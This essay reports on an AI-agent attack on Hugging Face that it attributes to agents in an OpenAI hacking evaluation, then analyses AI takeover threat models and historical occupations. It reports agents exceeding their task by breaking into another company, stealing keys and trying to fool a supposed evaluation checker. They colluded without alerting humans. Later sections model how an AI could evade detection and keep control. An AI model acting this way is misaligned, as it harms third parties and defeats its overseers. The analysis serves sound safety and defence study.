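Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in an attack on the company, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents came from an OpenAI evaluation of how well AI models can attack software.

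They spent the first two days mostly preparing and reached Hugging Face's internal systems early on Saturday 11 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, counts 7,677 actions that day. A person taking one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days to complete all 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with noticing the attack. The company uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. According to noze, however, several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which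 suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The company cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. It did so before OpenAI made contact, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, compared with a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did there |
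|---|---|
| Datasets | Reached five, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability |
| Passwords and keys | Took several that internal services used |
| Internal servers | Gained administrator rights over several groups of machines |
| Internal database | Read it but did not change it |
| Source code | Gained the power to change it, but the company found no unauthorised changes |
| Customer records | Saw only technical data about searches |
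| Public models, datasets and software packages | No sign of tampering |

The agents therefore had very wide access, caused limited harm and did not keep control. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers and replace its passwords and keys, but its public service was intact. noze blames three ordinary configuration mistakes for turning a small intrusion into a serious one. This fits the low-bar argument that attackers seldom need brilliant plans.

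It is less clear how much the defence contributed to the good outcome. The agents were looking for information that would help them cheat in their evaluation, and had no apparent interest in wrecking the company. Most of them had also stopped before the lockout. At about 1.30 am on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something unrelated to Hugging Face shut them down.

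### How 700 agents worked together

The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

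OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. That is far below Karnofsky's numbers, but most companies could not assign that many people to one project over a weekend.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents the researchers sampled had received work that began with it. Others specialised in particular parts of the attack. Once one agent reported a way into Hugging Face, hundreds stopped their current work, and within hours more than 90 per cent of the established agents on the board were taking part. In 2020, the CDC had no comparable way to reassign even 20 people to work on its coronavirus test.

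Many agents also accepted losses for the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results might help others. Agents with little time left passed on their notes so that others could continue the work. The group as a whole was less durable, and its activity fell sharply after agents including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators stopped on 12 July, although a lack of useful results probably contributed. On 13 July, one of the remaining agents mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and waited for it to recover.

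Coordination often broke down in familiar ways. The agents let one another object to risky steps, but one waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages with digital keys so that others could check the sender.

The agents' worst mistake, which they all shared, was to assume that a checker would reject answers they had obtained improperly. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tests within hours of setting up the board. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such checker, so the agents could have handed those answers in. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the supposed checker, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. This resembles a common-mode failure. The 1,200 agents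 were little better than one at noticing the error because they had read the same paper about the test and drawn the same conclusion.

The account has some weaknesses. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and the researchers relied heavily on AI to read the records because there were too many for three people. They warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

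### Whether AI systems would check one another

The Hugging Face attack gives some support both to Barak and Edelman, who expect people to have AI on their side, and to Karnofsky, who fears that all the AI systems would cooperate against people.

The agents did very little to stop one another. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and some questioned whether it was ethical, but only one clear refusal appears in the published account. One agent persuaded another not to email a researcher for access to data, on the grounds that this would be manipulative, but the agent that objected may well have joined the attack later. A different agent gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

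A human plot with 1,200 members would be very unlikely to stay secret for a year, so the lack of informers among the agents is worrying. But the evidence covers only a few days, and it doesn't show that a much larger group would have no informers. If one agent in 100,000 were willing to report the others, a group of 1,200 would probably contain no informers, while a group of a million would contain about ten. Some agents also wrote that they had no way to report what they had seen. Giving them one seems like an easy precaution for developers to take.

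The agents rarely tried to hide from people either, and they left tens of thousands of messages that anyone at OpenAI with access could have read. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the attackers until 21 July. Human overseers can therefore miss a large group of agents even when the agents make little effort to hide.

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher said the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. Their shared aims may owe a lot to that training and to the similar tests they had to pass. Systems from rival companies, working for owners with opposed interests, might behave quite differently.

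AI also helped to investigate the attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct what had happened, and Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to study agents that included copies of itself. They did not catch it lying, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. AI investigation therefore provides a check, but a weaker one than an independent human reader with enough time would provide.

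### Many attempts and long plans

A longer takeover plan is still less likely to succeed, because each step is another chance to fail. If all of AISI's 32 steps are equally hard, a 60 per cent chance of finishing them means about a 98.4 per cent chance of success at each step. At that rate, a 100-step plan would succeed about one time in five.

Trying again helps much less if a failure can alert the defenders. Suppose the attacker makes attempts one after another, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, and each failure has a 50 per cent chance of alerting defenders, who then stop all further attempts. The overall chance of success is only about 33 per cent, however many copies the attacker has.

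Having many agents helps much more when they can save their progress. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. A single agent that gets one try at each step would finish about one time in a million. If five agents try each step independently, and all of them move on as soon as one succeeds, they have a 53 per cent chance of finishing. The agents at Hugging Face worked rather like this, because each breakthrough on the board became the starting point for hundreds of others.

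This answers much of the objection for tasks such as searching a network, where an agent can tell whether a step worked and retry it if it failed. It does not help with a step that the attacker can try only once, or that every copy gets wrong for the same reason.

AI systems are also becoming more reliable over longer tasks. AISI cites results implying that the length of software tasks they can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which would be about a sevenfold increase in a year. However, Barak and Edelman's main concern is that people are unpredictable, and improvement at software tasks would not change that.

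### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can also take advantage of number and speed. Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task it says would usually take days. AISI spent two weeks using various models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Owners have an advantage over attackers here because they can give the model full information about their systems and don't have to avoid setting off alarms.

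At first Hugging Face could not use the strongest models for its investigation. The logs contained real attack commands, and commercial models' safeguards blocked these commands because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It now advises other organisations to have a capable model ready before they need one.

The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that Hugging Face has a business interest in promoting downloadable models. The chip maker Nvidia also sees such models as useful for defence and has launched an alliance to promote them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that in some cases they might help attackers more than defenders, Help Net Security reports. Both may be right about different situations, because a downloadable model would help a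 company that is already under attack, but nobody can take it back from criminals once it is released.

Another approach is to give trusted defenders access to strong models before everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak do this, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack. The head start may be short, because AISI found that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

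Finding a software flaw early helps only if users install the fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws known to be under attack, counting from when a fix became available. Mass attacks on such flaws typically appeared within five days. These figures predate current AI models, but they show that the main delay was in installing fixes. If AI made attacks instant, organisations would be exposed for about 55 days instead of 50. Halving the time defenders take to install fixes would reduce that exposure to less than 30 days.

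Attacks on many more flaws may therefore matter more than faster attacks on each one. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, a team that could install 20 repairs a month has 200 to install. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more searching to favour defenders eventually, but this depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. AI could help write and test the repairs, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can restart its machines.

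### Access without a break-in

An AI adversary may not have to break in, because institutions deliberately give AI agents access to their systems. An assistant that cannot read email, change code or make payments is of limited use. Institutions also give AI agents access for defence. Hugging Face's monitoring works only because a language model has access to the company's security data, and the model that investigated the attack had to read records containing stolen passwords.

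An AI agent can learn a lot from even modest access. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a restricted area of its research platform and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Most of the evidence from intrusions and red teams is about keeping outsiders out, but an AI agent could do harm with access it already has. If a company let an agent approve payments of up to £10,000, the agent could send £500,000 a day to fake suppliers by approving 50 payments at that limit. An accountant might notice the payments, but software that looks for intruders probably would not.

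Access that an institution has granted is in some ways easier to take back than access that was stolen. Hugging Face had to work out which passwords the agents had stolen, whereas a company that gave an agent one account can close it in a minute. But the company can do this only if it notices the problem and can manage without the agent. If it has let its accounts staff go, closing the account would also stop payments to its real suppliers.

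The risk grows when many institutions rely on the same few models, because a fault in one model could affect all its users at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. A hostile model would have the same reach, and its copies might also work together. Institutions can reduce this risk by giving each agent only the access its task requires and by using models from different developers. Both precautions make the agents less convenient, so a company will be tempted to skip them if its competitors do.

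## From causing damage to holding power

To take over, an AI system with access to thousands of networks would still have to cause serious harm, survive the human response, and then keep control for as long as anybody might try to take it back. The low-bar argument's third premise is that an adversary could do all of this before the defenders recovered.

States have rarely got that far by hacking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) points out that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but attackers have almost always used them for limited, tactical purposes. Sulmeyer attributes this to attackers' inability to predict the effects of their operations confidently, the obstacles created by official secrecy, and a shortage of experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts.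 This is a good reason to expect more damage, but a weaker reason to expect lasting control, because a badly damaged country may still be able to throw the attacker out.

### A plan with 20 steps

Suppose a takeover plan has 20 steps, and the attacker has to complete each one before starting the next. Each try at a step succeeds with chance *p*. When a try fails, the defenders notice with chance *d* and end the plan. If they don't notice, the attacker tries again.

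Let *q* be the chance that the attacker eventually completes a given step. It either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back where it started, so

q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q

and therefore

q = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

The chance of completing the whole plan is q<sup>20</sup>.

| Attacker | Defenders notice half of all failures | Defenders notice 5 per cent of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (90 per cent of tries succeed) | 34 per cent | 90 per cent |
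| Mediocre (50 per cent of tries succeed) | 0.03 per cent | 38 per cent |

A mediocre attacker facing inattentive defenders does slightly better than a skilled attacker facing attentive ones. If nobody stopped them, the skilled attacker would fail about twice while completing the 20 steps, and the mediocre one about 20 times. Attentive defenders would notice about one of the two failures, and inattentive defenders about one of the 20.

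This supports the low-bar argument, since poor detection can make up for a large shortfall in the attacker's skill. But modest improvements in detection would also help defenders a lot. If the inattentive defenders noticed 10 per cent of failures instead of 5, the mediocre attacker's chance would fall from 38 to 15 per cent. If they noticed 20 per cent, it would fall below 3 per cent.

Noticing a failure here includes acting on it, which staff at the government-services organisation in CISA's paired test did not do.

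### Open conflict, shared flaws and repairs

The least realistic assumption is that only failures give the attacker away. That may be true of stealing a password, but defenders will notice the seizure of a power grid even if it succeeds. Suppose the last five steps happen in the open, where any failure ends the plan. The mediocre attacker's chance of success falls from 38 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while the skilled attacker's falls only from 34 to 26 per cent. Poor detection can let a mediocre attacker reach open conflict, but winning from there will probably take much more skill. This depends on defenders responding quickly once they can see the attack. If they hesitate, as many governments did in early 2020, the attacker gets more tries.

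The plan is easier to carry out when several steps rely on the same flaw. If ten of the 20 steps share a flaw, and completing one of them completes all ten, the plan has only 11 separate steps. The mediocre attacker's chance of success then rises from 38 to 58 per cent.

Attackers also have blind spots, which are steps they cannot complete however often they try. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of being a blind spot, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 38 to 14 per cent.

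The effect of parallel attempts depends on whether defenders share warnings. Suppose the mediocre attacker runs five separate plans against inattentive defenders and needs only one to succeed. If the five groups of defenders never communicate, its chance of success is 91 per cent. If the plans advance at the same pace and one noticed failure alerts every group and ends all five plans, its chance is about 2 per cent. In that case the attacker would do better with a single plan, because five plans produce far more failures for somebody to notice.

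Repairs also lengthen the plan. If defenders win back one step for every two that the attacker completes, the attacker needs 38 successes instead of 20, and the mediocre attacker's chance falls to 16 per cent. Repairs would hardly reduce that attacker's chance if they were as short-lived as those at Germany's synthetic oil plants, which bombers kept returning to attack.

These numbers suggest that the number of weak institutions matters less than whether anyone notices the attack, passes on the warning and can still act once the attack is in the open. None of them is an estimate for a real takeover, which might have five steps or 500.

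### What the response might cost

RAND has started to study how governments might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response.

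*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme options for use against an AI system that has spread around the world: shutting down the global Internet, deploying specialised AI against the rogue system, and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area.

A pulse or a shutdown would badly hurt the people who ordered it, since their hospitals, food deliveries and armed forces also depend on electronics and communications. A government might therefore wait for proof that it had no alternative. The attacker could use that delay, and could also try to keep the harm below the level that would justify such a response. But an AI system needs working computers and electricity at least as much as people do, so these measures would seriously threaten it too.

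### Extinction and control

Vermeer also led a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. He summarises the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

Vermeer's team concluded that human extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. Ordinary climate change would also leave people somewhere to live, but a deliberate release of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not. The team thought engineered pathogens were a plausible threat too, although isolated communities would be very hard to reach. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people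 would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

The team identified four things that an AI system would need, and judged that it would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
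- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI system need not limit itself to the three methods the researchers had thought of. This objection is fair, though no one can assess a method before it has been described.

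Its stronger objection is that people who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in May 1940. The Observatory calculates that Germany gained control by killing about 0.01 per cent of the population.

That figure is too low, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion that had already killed thousands. The Dutch were also giving in to a German army that was deep inside the country and threatening to bomb other cities. But even a figure several times higher would be tiny compared with extinction, so the Observatory's main point holds.

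Control also removes one of the four requirements, because an AI system that ruled people could make them run the power stations. It would still need some means of coercion and, probably, human helpers. The Observatory adds that a system with permanent control could cause extinction later by any means it chose. RAND's conclusion is therefore reassuring about a direct attempt to kill everyone, but much less relevant to a takeover.

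However, a conqueror that seeks control rather than extinction has to keep that control while its opponents are still alive. Germany lost the Netherlands after five years, so it never had decisive power there.

### What conquerors did with victory

To win decisive power, a conqueror has to keep making its position safer after the takeover. Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance each month of winning back control. The conqueror then has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year, but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting five. If it can halve that risk each month from the month before, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never losing control.

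The United States did not manage this in Iraq or Afghanistan, despite quick military success. In 2003 its forces took Baghdad three weeks after invading Iraq. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of armed men lost their income, and ministries lost many of the people who knew how to run them. An insurgency followed, and American troops could not end it, even when their number peaked at about 170,000 in 2007. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost Kabul five weeks after the American bombing began in 2001, and took it back in 2021.

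These failures are imperfect evidence of how a ruthless conqueror would fare. The United States wanted to leave friendly governments behind and go home, and its enemies knew they could wait. But ruthlessness is not always enough. The Soviet Union fought a much more brutal war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and also failed.

By contrast, the political scientist Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless conquerors could profit from occupying industrial societies. Many scholars had believed that conquering modern economies was now pointless, because nobody can force skilled people to work well. Liberman's cases included western Europe under Germany and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. People in industrial societies produce far more than they need to survive, so an occupier can take a lot. They also depend on wages, rations and transport that an occupier can cut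 off. By later estimates, German demands took more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942 and about half in 1943.

Germany could do this partly because local officials and police stayed at work. In the Netherlands, the queen and her ministers fled to London, but the most senior civil servants stayed and kept the ministries running, partly because they feared that German replacements would be worse. Dutch population records were unusually thorough, and an official designed a new identity card that was very hard to forge. The occupiers used these records to find Jews and murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country.

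Institutions that keep working can serve whoever commands them. After 1945 the Americans kept the Japanese emperor and most of the civil service, and had a far easier time than the later occupiers of Iraq and Afghanistan. In Iraq, the occupiers broke up institutions they might have ruled through, and Afghanistan had few strong ones outside its cities. A well-run country with complete records and obedient officials could therefore be harder to conquer than one with slow and divided institutions, but easier to hold once conquered.

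Refusing to cooperate is possible but expensive. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923, miners and railway workers stopped cooperating. The German government supported them by printing money, which made already ruinous inflation much worse. It called off the resistance in September, and France and Belgium then got their coal.

All these conquerors eventually lost control, though. Outside armies drove Germany out of western Europe. The Soviet Union held eastern Europe for more than 40 years, until its leaders decided in 1989 not to use force to keep it. An adversary that had defeated every country would have no outside army to fear, and might stay willing to use force. But it would need people or robots to arrest anyone who disobeyed. An AI system without enough robots would depend on human police, who can change sides.

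### An AI strategist against people with AI tools

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI system would be much better than people at planning over such long periods. They accept that systems with long-term goals may exist, but argue that for people to lose control, such systems must also be the only ones that can be powerful in several important fields. Otherwise people could keep up by using AI for short tasks, such as writing software or designing a bridge, and checking the results.

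Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both have excellent engineers, so the all-AI company would win easily only if its chief executive were a far better strategist than the human. They see little evidence that it would be.

Long-range strategy may be hard for AI to learn. Suppose a system gets feedback only at the end of a task, and each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the end of a 100-action task about 37 per cent of the time, but will finish a 1,000-action task only about once in 23,000 attempts. It also cannot replay a real takeover to try something different, as a chess program can with an earlier position. An AI system could still practise parts of the plan, such as breaking into simulated networks, so this difficulty applies most to the parts that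 depend on how whole societies react.

A reader of the essay objected that the AI system needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all such strategies. That standard is too strict, because the system would have to recognise the winning strategy in advance among many that look equally good.

A critic on the Alignment Forum raised an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that Barak and Edelman had treated only one route to losing control. A system with a long-term goal might perform well in training in order to keep that goal. If the human-led company used such systems as engineers and advisers, they could be working against it. Barak and Edelman had suggested that people might extract safe short-term tools from long-term systems, but in the discussion of their essay, Edelman agreed that this was more likely than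 not to be extremely hard.

Unpredictability helps the defenders most against plans that depend on foreseeing particular events. An attacker that steadily gathers money, computers and allies becomes stronger in most possible futures, and doesn't have to know which one will happen. A conqueror can likewise hold a country for years by reacting to resistance as it appears. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that an elaborate secret plan would work, but much less reason to doubt that slow accumulation would.

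### Keeping power away from capable systems

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason for optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI systems to become increasingly capable, but think people can stop them from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

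Narayanan and Kapoor draw their defences mostly from ordinary engineering and computer security. An institution can give each AI system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong. Other defences are outside the AI system. For example, email filters and safer browsers help protect people from fraudulent emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kinds of defence to work against both human misuse and AI systems that act against their users' wishes.

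They call their overall strategy resilience, by which they mean acting now to get better at handling unexpected developments. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that institutions should be ready to adapt because they can't foresee or prevent every harm. In slides based on the same work, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

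The essay *AI is not normal technology* says they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. Its author thinks it is deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anybody trusted it with serious decisions. OpenAI's agents reached another company's internal systems, though nobody had trusted them with that access. But Hugging Face cut them off with the kind of monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although most of the agents had already stopped.

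Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this may offer little protection, because an adversary that controlled wages and food would not need that kind of persuasion. Many officials in occupied Europe stayed in their jobs because they needed the pay, feared punishment or thought they were protecting the public.

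Resilience can also help an adversary that has taken power, since a power company that repairs its network within a day may be restoring it for new rulers. Narayanan and Kapoor's version partly deals with this, because they want to prevent power from becoming concentrated as well as to repair damage. They acknowledge that this conflicts with plans to defend against superintelligence by putting AI under central control. A central authority could act faster, but an attacker that captured it would gain a great deal at once. Spreading powerful AI more widely avoids that single target, but they accept that it might also release a system that nobody can control.

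The conflict is smaller for physical infrastructure. Regional power companies could keep the staff, manual controls and legal authority they would need to run their own plants if they had good reason to believe an attacker was issuing the national control centre's orders. This would cost money and might slow the response to an ordinary blackout, but it would make the centre much less useful to anyone who seized it.
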